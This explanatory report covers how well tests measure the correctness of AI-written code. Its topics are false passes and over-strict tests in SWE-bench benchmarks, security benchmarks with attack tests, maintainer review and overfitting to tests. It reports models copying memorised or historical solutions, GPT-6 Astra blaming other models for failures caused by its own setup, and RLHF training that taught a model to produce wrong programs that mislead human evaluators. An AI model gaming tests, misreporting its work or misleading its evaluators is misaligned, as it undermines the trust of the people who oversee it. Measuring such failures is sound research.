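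The added tests can also be unfair. The SWE-ABS team inspected its tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks rejected patches merely for differing from the reference patch. The team corrected these tests before calculating the 19.78% figure. Without those 53 tasks, the tests reject 1,683 patches, or about 15%.

Wang and colleagues' 7.8% is probably the most reliable figure, because it comes from tests the developers wrote for their own projects. It is a minimum for the three agents they studied. The higher figures are plausible but rely more on AI-written tests or reviewers' judgment.

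Leaderboard readers often see none of these corrections. In *What's in a Benchmark?*, Martinez and Franch (2026) found that software engineering researchers who submit results to SWE-bench typically distinguish passing patches from correct ones, while papers aimed at AI researchers report only the passes.

### Tests that reject correct code

A test is over-strict if it rejects a correct program. Over-strict tests make a benchmark score too low, while false passes make it too high. A benchmark can have both problems.

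OpenAI looked for over-strict tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. It audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited tasks. The share in the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for the model, but the flawed tasks it found already make up about 16% of the 500.

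In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imported a function named `get_annotation`. The issue did not mention that name, so a correct patch that used a different one would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One SymPy task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

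OpenAI also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the reference patches or task descriptions from memory, because the public projects were in their training data. Overly strict tests make this problem worse. One Django task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model without that information could write an equally good solution and fail the tests.

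OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor from Scale AI. Its 731 public tasks use several programming languages and often require changes to several files. Within eight months, the best models' pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher confirmed problems in 200 of them, and human engineers, with five reviewing each task, confirmed problems in 249. The problems included over-strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that covered too little and let incomplete patches pass. The engineers chose this last problem as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the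 agents did so for 4.1%.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in the same post, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to July 8, 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

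### Where the benchmarks stand in late 2026

Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro in October 2026. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report repairing 391 of the 731 tasks and discarding 89, leaving 642. The repaired and discarded tasks make up a larger share than OpenAI's 30%, but the figures are not directly comparable because 228 of the repairs mainly concerned the grading setup, such as the scripts that run the tests.

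The most common defect in the tasks themselves, affecting 141 of them, was a requirement that the tests enforced but the description never stated. In one, a program had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The agents' programs followed the description and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". Dan and colleagues added the missing rule to the description and left the test unchanged. To check such repairs, the team had an engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference patch write a solution from the new description, and kept the repair only if that solution passed.

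Insufficient tests were the main defect in 34 tasks. One task called for a cache, which stores data so that a program can fetch it again quickly. The task's tests would have passed a cache that never saved or found anything. The engineers generally did not write new tests for such tasks, and they discarded 33 of the 34.

In October, the best of the 11 systems, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's coding tool, passed 99.4% of the remaining tasks, and the weakest passed 87.2%. Results varied more on 51 selected hard tasks, from 52.9% to 98.0%. The original SWE-bench also separates the best systems poorly, and *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) argues that its leaderboard can no longer rank its top entries.

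A score of 99.4% can overstate the share of patches that are correct. The SWE-ABS team had also strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro, and the agents' scores fell by an average of 16.46 percentage points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. The stronger tests exposed false passes in about half of the tasks on Verified and a comparable share on Pro. Dan and colleagues found insufficient tests in far fewer tasks, partly because they mainly compared documents without running anything. Many wrong patches may therefore still pass the tests for the remaining 642 tasks.

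### What survives the added tests

More tests can expose incorrect programs that had passed, but they cannot prove that the remaining programs are correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls this one-sided evidence and describes a corrected score as an upper limit on the true score, because some weak tests always remain. The corrected score is an upper limit only if the added tests don't reject correct patches. Some of the SWE-ABS tests did so before the team corrected them, and such tests can make the corrected score too low.

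The rule of three doesn't give a valid failure rate for a program that passes 764 HumanEval+ tests either, because most of the test inputs are variations on about 30 seeds per problem, not random samples of what users would enter.

These benchmarks contain functional tests, so they don't measure whether a patch is secure or whether a project's maintainers would accept it. Separate benchmarks try to measure security, and the research organization METR has studied whether maintainers would accept patches.

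Passing a re-test can be weak evidence of correctness, as the two sets of tests for SWE-bench Verified show. UTBoost's tests lowered the 30 agents' scores by an average of only 0.7 percentage points, while the SWE-ABS tests lowered the same agents' original scores by an average of 14.56 points. At least 2,079 of the patches that the SWE-ABS tests rejected had passed both the original tests and UTBoost's.

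## Attack tests on code that works

A program can do its job on every input its users enter and still let a stranger read their data. Security researchers call a flaw a vulnerability if it lets someone make the program do something its owner did not permit. Functional tests, which check whether a program does its intended job, reveal little about vulnerabilities. Researchers look for them with security tests, which feed the program hostile input and check that no harm follows.

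Functional tests miss vulnerabilities because they sample ordinary use, while an attacker searches for one harmful input and can then use it repeatedly.

### A form that stores names

Suppose a club's website has a form for new members. To store a name, the program sends the database a command in SQL, a language that many databases use. It builds the command by joining strings, which are pieces of text:

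`"INSERT INTO members (name) VALUES ('" + name + "')"`

If Ana joins, the database receives `INSERT INTO members (name) VALUES ('Ana')` and stores her name. A tester could enter hundreds of ordinary names, find each one in the members list, and conclude that the form works.

The single quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. If the name itself contains one, the database treats it as the end of the name and reads the rest as part of the command. In an attack called SQL injection, an attacker enters a name followed by a quotation mark and an instruction. Depending on the database and its settings, they may be able to read, change or delete other members' data. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) tried this attack on a program written by the AI model Mistral Large and extracted every record in their test database, including a made-up credit card number.

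The usual remedy is to send the command and the name to the database separately, so that the database never treats any part of the name as an instruction. Ana would see no difference between the two versions of the form, but a member called O'Brien might, because the apostrophe would make the unsafe version fail with an error. Because the error affects one surname, it looks like a minor bug, even though the flaw behind it can expose the whole database.

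Some vulnerabilities don't change a program's answers, so tests that check only the answers miss them. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a password-checking function that a coding agent wrote for the website framework Django. The function gave the right answers, but it replied immediately for accounts without a usable password, while the secure version imitates a slow calculation in such cases. An attacker could time the replies to work out which usernames exist.

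### Testing function and security on the same program

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), by Hammond Pearce and colleagues, is a well-known early study of the security of AI-written code. It tested GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, on tasks that easily lead to serious security flaws. According to a later review, *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. The figure is now mainly of historical interest because it describes a 2021 tool and the study did not test whether the programs worked.

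Measuring security alone can be misleading because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. Measuring function on separate tasks does not solve the problem, but Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) write that most studies of secure code generation measure the two separately. For example, the training method SafeCoder had seemed to make a model's code much more secure without making it work less often. When Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested security and function on the same programs in *CWEval*, they found that the share of working programs fell from 30.8% to 15.4% after the training, and the share that were both working and secure fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. They suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive code.

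The CWEval benchmark has 119 short tasks in five programming languages. The tasks cover 31 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog. The task descriptions explain what a function should do without mentioning security. Each task has two oracles, one for functionality and one for security, and both test the same program. The security oracle may check behavior as well as output, such as whether the program finishes in time or reads memory it should not.

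Each task also comes with a secure reference program that passes both sets of tests and an insecure one that passes only the functional tests. Together they show that the security tests can detect the flaw and that a programmer can avoid it without losing any functionality. In the original results, 80.8% of GPT-4o's programs passed the functional tests, but only 50.2% passed the security tests as well.

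*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whole back ends, the server programs that handle an application's requests and store its data. Its 392 tasks combine 28 descriptions of back ends with 14 frameworks. Security experts wrote attacks for each description and refined them on sample solutions by people and by an AI model. Some attacks send hostile requests, and others inspect what the program has stored, for example to see whether it protects passwords properly.

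The attacks succeeded against about half of the back ends that had passed their functional tests. One task was a calculator that receives a sum as text. The easiest solution is to run the text as code, which gives the right answer to "2 + 3" but also lets a visitor run other code on the server.

Zhao and colleagues built SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from real Python projects. For each task, they found a change in which developers had fixed a vulnerability, went back to the version before the fix and removed the vulnerable feature. A coding agent then writes the feature from a description. The researchers run the project's functional tests on the result, as well as security tests based on the ones the developers added with the fix. They kept a task only if the developers' code from before the fix passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, so in every case human programmers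 had already made the kind of mistake being tested for.

The agent with the most working solutions, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, passed the functional tests on 57.0% of tasks and both sets of tests on 11.8%. Its instructions already included a general reminder about security. Telling it which type of weakness to avoid raised the share of tasks that passed both sets only to 15.1%, and slightly fewer of its solutions worked.

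### The functionality-security gap

The functionality-security gap is the share of generated programs that pass the functional tests minus the share that pass both the functional and security tests. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 80 pass the functional tests and 50 pass both. The gap is 30 percentage points. A user who accepts all 80 programs that pass the functional tests accepts 30 (37.5%) with a known vulnerability.

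A small gap can also mean that few of a model's programs work. On SusVibes, the gap was 11.8 points for an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro and 45.2 points for one using Claude 4 Sonnet. But only 18.3% of the Gemini agent's solutions worked, and about 64% of those failed the security tests, compared with 79% of the Claude agent's working solutions. The Gemini agent's working code was therefore somewhat more secure, but by much less than the gaps suggest.

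Researchers can also calculate the gap from pass@*k* scores, which allow a model several attempts at each task.

### Are newer models safer?

*Smarter, but Not Safer*, a 2026 conference paper by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, measured the gap on CWEval for four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. With ten attempts per task, the latest versions had gaps of 10 points for GPT, 17.7 for Claude and 25.2 for Llama. The researchers concluded that security had improved more slowly than function, and that the security of code from Llama, which anyone can download, had not improved significantly.

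*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study, analyzed 380,800 CWEval programs from 32 models in seven families. The models were released between February 2024 and August 2026. In every family, the newest flagship model produced a larger share of programs that both worked and passed the security tests than the oldest one. No family closed the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that also passed the security tests. With one attempt per task, the newest flagships' gaps ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

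These verdicts differ partly because a model can become safer without much narrowing the gap between how often its programs work and how often they also pass the security tests. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that also passed the security tests rose from 38% to about 66%, so the gap only fell from 31 points to 28. For someone who wants to know how likely a new program is to be secure, the 66% is more useful than the gap.

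"Not safer" also understates some of Cannavale and colleagues' own results. They call the improvement in GPT and Claude marginal, at about 5 points, but that is roughly the change from the first version to the second. From the first version to the last, the gap narrowed by about 22 points for GPT and 13 for Claude.

The main factual disagreement is about models with downloadable weights. Of these, Cannavale and colleagues studied only Llama. Santos de Moura and colleagues studied five other families and found that the gap narrowed significantly in all five by the newest version, for at least one of the two attempt counts they report. Llama seems unrepresentative of such models.

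Some of the improvement may not carry over to other code, because most of the 32 models came out after CWEval and their training data may include its tasks. Santos de Moura and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the progress look larger than it is.

Progress is also uneven across types of weakness. Nearly all the models still wrote outside text into log files without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. On a text-search task, newer models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek did worse than older ones. The older models wrote a plain search, while the newer ones wrote programs that accept regular expressions, which are flexible text patterns. An attacker can write one that takes the program an extremely long time to process.

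The libraries a program uses can matter more to its security than the model. On tasks involving digital signature checks, 73% of the working programs in Go were insecure, compared with 4% in Python. The Python library requires the programmer to name the algorithm for checking the signature, which prevents the mistake that made most of the others insecure.

### Larger tasks in real projects

CWEval's tasks require only a single function, and the results are worse on larger projects. Kadam tested thirteen current models in October 2026 and found that more capable models generally wrote more secure code. Even so, frontier agents wrote code that worked but was insecure on about four in ten SusVibes tasks.

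*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), also published in October, turned 150 vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven languages. Each vulnerability produced three tasks: filling in missing code, writing whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The task descriptions were neutral about security, and the agents could not see the functional or security tests. Six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The agent that did best on security, which used Claude Fable 5, passed both sets of tests on 25.1% of tasks.

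In one task, an agent using Kimi K3 wrote a service that imports uploaded YAML files. The agent wrote its own tests, fixed an edge case they revealed and ended up with 33 checks. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The code used the YAML reader's default setting, which lets an uploaded file determine what kinds of objects the program creates. Agents using Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the reader's safe setting and passed.

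The agents did best on flaws that careful programming prevents anyway, such as reading past the end of a block of memory, and worst when security depended on an unstated rule, such as which data a reply may reveal. Across all six agents, 34.3% of attempts on memory tasks passed both sets of tests, compared with 0.7% on tasks about exposing information.

Adding one sentence that asked for secure code helped three of the four agents tested with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's code passed both sets of tests on 46.2% of tasks, up from 24.7%, with little loss of function. But users who do not know security is a concern are unlikely to add that sentence.

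The table compares results for a single attempt per task.

| Benchmark and model | Works | Works and passes security tests | Gap in points | Working programs that fail security tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, GPT-4o | 80.8% | 50.2% | 30.6 | 38% |
| CWEval, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% | 28 | 30% |
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 45.2 | 79% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 64.4 | 72% |
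| The same, with a security reminder | 87.6% | 46.2% | 41.4 | 47% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's gap was 13 points on CWEval but 64 on Last Secure Code Benchmark, so the gap depends heavily on the choice of tasks. It may be larger on the second benchmark because Wu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, many of which depend on unstated rules. The amount of code probably does not explain the difference, because the agents' share of secure solutions did not fall when Wu and colleagues asked them to write more.

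These percentages are not estimates for software in general, because the researchers chose tasks in which a serious mistake is possible. In SusVibes and most of Last Secure Code Benchmark, a human programmer had already made one. Audits of live applications are better evidence of how common such flaws are in practice.

### Attack tests and static analysis

Static analysis examines code for flaws without running it. Many tools search for known dangerous patterns. They are fast and can check large amounts of code, including parts that no test runs.

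A successful attack is stronger evidence than a warning from a static analysis tool, because it shows that the flaw is real. These tools can flag harmless code or miss a flaw written in an unfamiliar way. Peng and colleagues show both errors with a task about checking a web address before sending a visitor to it. CodeQL, a widely used tool, caught two insecure solutions, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one. Santos de Moura and colleagues describe an earlier study of Copilot's code in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.5% of samples, while people reading the code found it in 73.8%.

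Blain and Noiseux report an even larger difference. They used a solver, a program that looks for values meeting a mathematical condition, to find numbers that would trigger a flaw. Six existing tools missed 88 of the 90 flaws it found. However, Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose tool they were testing. The missed flaws were also mostly of one kind, in which a calculation of how much memory to reserve produces a number too large for the computer to store correctly. The result therefore does not show that static tools miss 98% of all vulnerabilities.

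Vero and colleagues note that static analysis can reason about every path through a program, whereas an attack test covers only the paths it executes. The two methods also work well together, and the BaxBench team used a static tool to get ideas for attacks.

Reducing a tool's warnings can give a false impression of progress. Kadam compared 66 techniques for improving AI-written code and found that the security techniques reduced warnings far more often than they increased the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

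### Security tests are also finite

A program that passes its security tests has withstood only the attacks that somebody tried. SusVibes averages 3.5 security tests per task, compared with 66.9 functional tests, and Last Secure Code Benchmark averages 6.8 security tests. Most of these tests target a known vulnerability, but the new code may contain a different one. Vero and colleagues therefore describe their security score as an upper limit.

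As with functional tests, that holds only if good programs pass the tests. Security tests taken from real projects can depend on how the developers wrote their fix, so a different but equally secure solution may fail. Zhao and colleagues checked all their security tests by hand and rewrote those with this problem.

Wu and colleagues found the opposite fault in many of the existing tests they had planned to use. Those tests searched the source code for certain text, so a vulnerable program could sometimes pass if its author added the right comments. The team wrote new tests that attack the running program. To check these tests, they pasted lines from the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments, which don't affect how it runs, and confirmed that the code still failed.

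Even a well-designed security test covers only what it attacks. If a tester enters hostile text into the club's membership form and nothing bad happens, the form handled that text safely. The page that searches for members may still build its own command by joining strings, which would leave it open to attack.

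## Expert review of code that passed its tests

Someone who reads a program can notice a problem that nobody wrote a test for. In open-source projects, this is the job of the maintainers, the developers who decide which patches to merge into the main code. They may also reject a working patch because it is hard to read, so a rejection points to a false pass only if the maintainer objected to what the code does.

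### Maintainers review patches from SWE-bench Verified

In March 2026, the research organization METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for their own projects. Two worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches addressed 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable.

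METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. It mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of the issues, for example, its adjusted score was 50%.

Even after the adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the benchmark's tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. After allowing for noise in the maintainers' decisions, METR concludes that they would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

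These figures count every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. METR checked this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests.

The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is hard to tell whether the variation comes from the projects or the reviewers.

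Perfectionism among the maintainers does not seem to explain the overall result. METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met roughly that standard, but the models' scores under it were still about half their test scores.

### Rejections for behavior and for style

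METR's maintainers could reject a patch because it did not resolve the issue or had bugs, because it broke other code, or because its quality was poor. A patch rejected for either of the first two reasons was a false pass. A patch rejected for poor quality may work correctly on every input but be long-winded or ignore the project's conventions. False passes therefore make up less than the one-half of patches that maintainers would reject.

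The reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly resolving the issue. With Claude 4 Opus, many failures shifted from failed tests to poor code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

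In an earlier and much smaller comparison, METR (2025) had an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed hidden tests written by the projects' developers in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then read 15 of the patches, four of which had passed, and judged that none could be merged without changes.

Core functionality was faulty in only one of the four patches that passed the tests but in all 11 that failed, so the tests and the reviewers agreed about the main behavior of 14 of the 15 patches. The reviewers would still have merged none of them. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other quality problems.

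METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had spent on the tasks. It calls these estimates very rough. The two projects have unusually high standards for documentation and testing, so the same patches might be acceptable elsewhere.

The two METR studies are hard to compare directly because the human patches averaged over 500 changed lines in the 2025 study and about 17 in the 2026 study. METR also told maintainers in the 2026 study to ignore missing tests.

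### What the 2026 result does not cover

METR does not claim to have found a basic limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might have prevented many of the quality problems.

The review also differed from ordinary work. The projects' automatic checks were unavailable because the issues were old. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests, which may have made some maintainers less suspicious of the code's behavior. Some may also have recognized human patches that their projects had already merged, or guessed from the style that an AI had written others.

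It is unclear whether the gap between models' test scores and their scores from maintainers is growing. Maintainer scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had led the benchmark at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, maintainer scores rose faster than test scores.

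Newer models are much more capable than those in the study. Kadam reports that the leading system reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified by September 2026, and that code from more capable models is generally easier to maintain. METR's estimate of one-half may therefore be too high for today's best models, at least for rejections over style.

### FrontierCode turns maintainers' standards into a benchmark

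Asking maintainers to read every patch is slow and must be repeated for each new model. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark that avoids this by having maintainers write down in advance what they would accept. The researchers work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers took part, and the benchmark's 150 tasks come from 36 open-source projects.

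Each task has a list of criteria. Some are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, and the rest are desirable qualities such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria that it meets. The benchmark uses several kinds of check:

| What it checks | How |
|---|---|
| Behavior | Runs tests. On complex tasks, an AI model first adapts them to details such as the function names the agent chose. |
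| Damage to existing features, and formatting | Runs commands such as the project's build and style checks |
| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Limits which files the patch may change and how much |
| Code quality | Has an AI model review the patch against written instructions |

The check on the agent's own tests catches tests that would pass regardless of what the agent did. Suppose an agent repairs a leap-year function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. A test on 2024 passes before and after the repair, so it is no evidence that the repair worked. A test on 1900 fails on the old function, as it should.

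In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. These are average scores, not acceptance rates. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero and no patch can score more than 100%, so the share of patches that cleared every blocker must have been at least as high as the average score. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version in which a run also scores zero if the agent unfairly looked up a solution online.

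A low score does not always mean that the code behaves wrongly. One task required agents to write a function called `LOG_WARNING`, which adds the word "warning" to a message and sends it to the error output, and to use it for every warning. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the others directly to the error output. The output on screen matched that of the maintainer's version, but the patch failed a blocker. The maintainer rejected it because it makes a future mistake more likely. If someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, only the first line of these warnings would move.

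Lu and colleagues tried to keep the grading from passing wrong solutions or failing valid ones. To test it, each task's author wrote a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution and a valid but unusual one. The paper reports 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro. However, Cognition has a commercial interest in coding benchmarks, and the figure is hard for outsiders to check because the company has no plans to publish the tasks.

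### Newer models on real work

The research group Epoch AI has compared the work of models released since METR's study with what it expects from its own staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November on tasks drawn from Epoch's work. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Only some of this work is programming. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the five areas that Epoch covered in an October round with slightly older models: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Building data tools and running experiments both involve code. The best models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work, so their overall failure to meet the standard is only weak evidence that their code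 is incorrect.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The experiment ran and produced a plausible result, and recognizing that the setup was at fault took someone who understood the experiment's purpose.

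Epoch's standard is also demanding. The leading models in October met 65% of the criteria, yet Hong and colleagues say that their work on every task would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it. Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

### How reliable are the experts?

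METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches, even though their own projects had previously merged all of them. Some of these rejections may be justified, since standards change and the earlier reviewers may have missed a fault. But the maintainers rated the human patches, on average, as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of the disagreements were over minor changes.

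The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. A model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% would have an adjusted score of 63% if the baseline were 54%, and about 43% if it were 80%. METR's published margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

The adjustment corrects for good patches that reviewers reject, but not for bad patches that they accept. Let *m* be the share of issues for which a model writes a good patch, and *b* the chance that a reviewer accepts a bad one. If reviewers accept 68% of good patches, whoever wrote them, the share they accept overall is:

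0.68*m* + *b*(1 − *m*)

With an acceptance rate of 34%, *m* is 50% if reviewers never accept a bad patch, but only about 41% if they accept one in ten. METR's human patches can't be used to estimate *b*, the rate at which reviewers accept bad patches, because the projects had merged all of them and METR treated them as good.

Measuring how many bugs reviewers miss requires code with known bugs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a 2024 paper from OpenAI, used code into which people had deliberately inserted bugs. AI models trained to write critiques caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code, though the models also reported bugs that did not exist. The models are now old, and the contractors were not maintainers reviewing their own projects, but the experiment showed that paid reviewers overlook bugs.

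Later evidence shows less directly that an expert's approval, like a passing test, can be wrong. Wang and colleagues read suspicious SWE-bench patches by hand and, in about two-thirds of cases, could not tell whether the patch was correct. Every SusVibes task involves a vulnerability that a real project's developers once let through.

### What reviewers can find and what it costs

Reviewers are most useful when the tests rest on a misunderstanding, such as the belief that every fourth year is a leap year, because a reviewer may know better. A maintainer may also know that users rely on a feature the issue does not mention.

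Reviewers can also spot damage elsewhere in the program, but Wang and colleagues found that running the rest of the project's existing tests catches some of it with less effort. A reviewer is needed for damage that those tests would miss.

The main drawback of expert review is the time it takes. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for the whole benchmark. After that, a computer can grade any number of patches, using AI models to judge quality in the maintainers' place. But the grading criteria cover only what the maintainers anticipated, so an unexpected mistake can still get through, as with ordinary tests.

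## Programs trained or selected to pass tests

The strength of a passing test as evidence depends on how the program was produced. A programmer who has never seen the tests cannot fit a function to them, so the function will probably fail unless it does most of its job. Passing is weaker evidence when a developer trains an AI model by rewarding it for passing tests, or generates many programs and keeps one that passes. Both methods favor correct programs, but they also favor wrong programs whose faults the tests miss.

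### How much a pass is worth

Optimizing programs to pass tests can make a pass much weaker evidence of correctness. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 candidate programs are correct, and that all 300 pass the tests, along with 10% of the 700 wrong ones (70 programs). A program that passes then has a 300 in 370 chance of being correct, or 81%. If optimizing for the tests raises the share of wrong programs that pass to 50% (350 programs), the chance falls to 300 in 650, or 46%.

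In general, if a share *q* of the programs are correct and a share *f* of the wrong ones pass:

P(correct | pass) = *q* ÷ (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *f*)

Passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 1/*f*. In the example, this factor drops from 10 to 2.

The example keeps *q* at 30%, but training normally raises it too. If *q* rises to 60% while *f* rises to 50%, a passing program has a 75% chance of being correct, down from 81%. The developer gets twice as many correct programs, but each pass is slightly less reliable. With *f* at 50%, *q* would have to reach 68% to bring the chance back to 81%. Whether optimization makes passes less trustworthy therefore depends on how much it raises *q* and *f*, which has to be measured.

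### Overfitting in automated program repair

Researchers met this problem before language models could write useful code. Early program repair tools such as GenProg made many small changes to a faulty program and kept a patch once all the tests passed. Such a patch is overfitted if it passes the tests used to select it but does not work more generally.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches that GenProg and two similar tools generated for a set of 105 bugs. GenProg had found patches that actually passed the tests for 18 bugs, but correct patches for only two. Another of the tools, AE, had passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for three. Most of the patches amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues then built a tool that could only delete functionality,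 and it found at least as many passing patches, and at least as many correct ones, as the tools it was compared with.

In *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) tested automated repair tools on small programs written by students, each with two independent test suites. They gave the tools one suite and graded the patches with the other. Patches from GenProg, one of the tools, passed every test it had been given, but on average only 68.7% of the tests in the other suite. If a program already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break something as to fix it. Suites that covered more of the code led to better patches. The students' own fixes also overfitted to the tests, so the problem is not limited to automated tools.

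### A model trained on the kind of tests people write

In program repair, wrong patches passed an automatic check. People who check programs by running them might be harder to fool, since they can choose new tests for each program. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined whether training could lead to wrong programs that these people also accept.

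In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, build an automatic scoring system that predicts those ratings, and train the model to score higher. Raters favor answers that look right to them, but these may still be wrong.

Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to build a reward in the usual way. In a pilot study, they found that evaluators often relied on simple tests and wrote an average of 2.4 per program. They therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They counted a test as simple if many of the model's earlier programs had passed it.

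The model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The problems came from APPS, a collection of programming puzzles with an average of 34 tests each. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its puzzle.

The evaluators were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python. They had ten minutes per program, during which they could read it, write tests and run it. They did not know whether a program came from the model before or after the training. They earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. The study covered 250 problems.

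| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that evaluators accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time spent per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more programs after the training, but the share of correct programs hardly changed. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, so the rise in approvals was not due to less effort.

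Suppose that evaluators accept every correct program and that 30% of programs are correct. By Bayes' rule, an approved program would then have about a 59% chance of being correct before the training and a 47% chance after it. Both chances would be lower if evaluators also rejected some correct programs.

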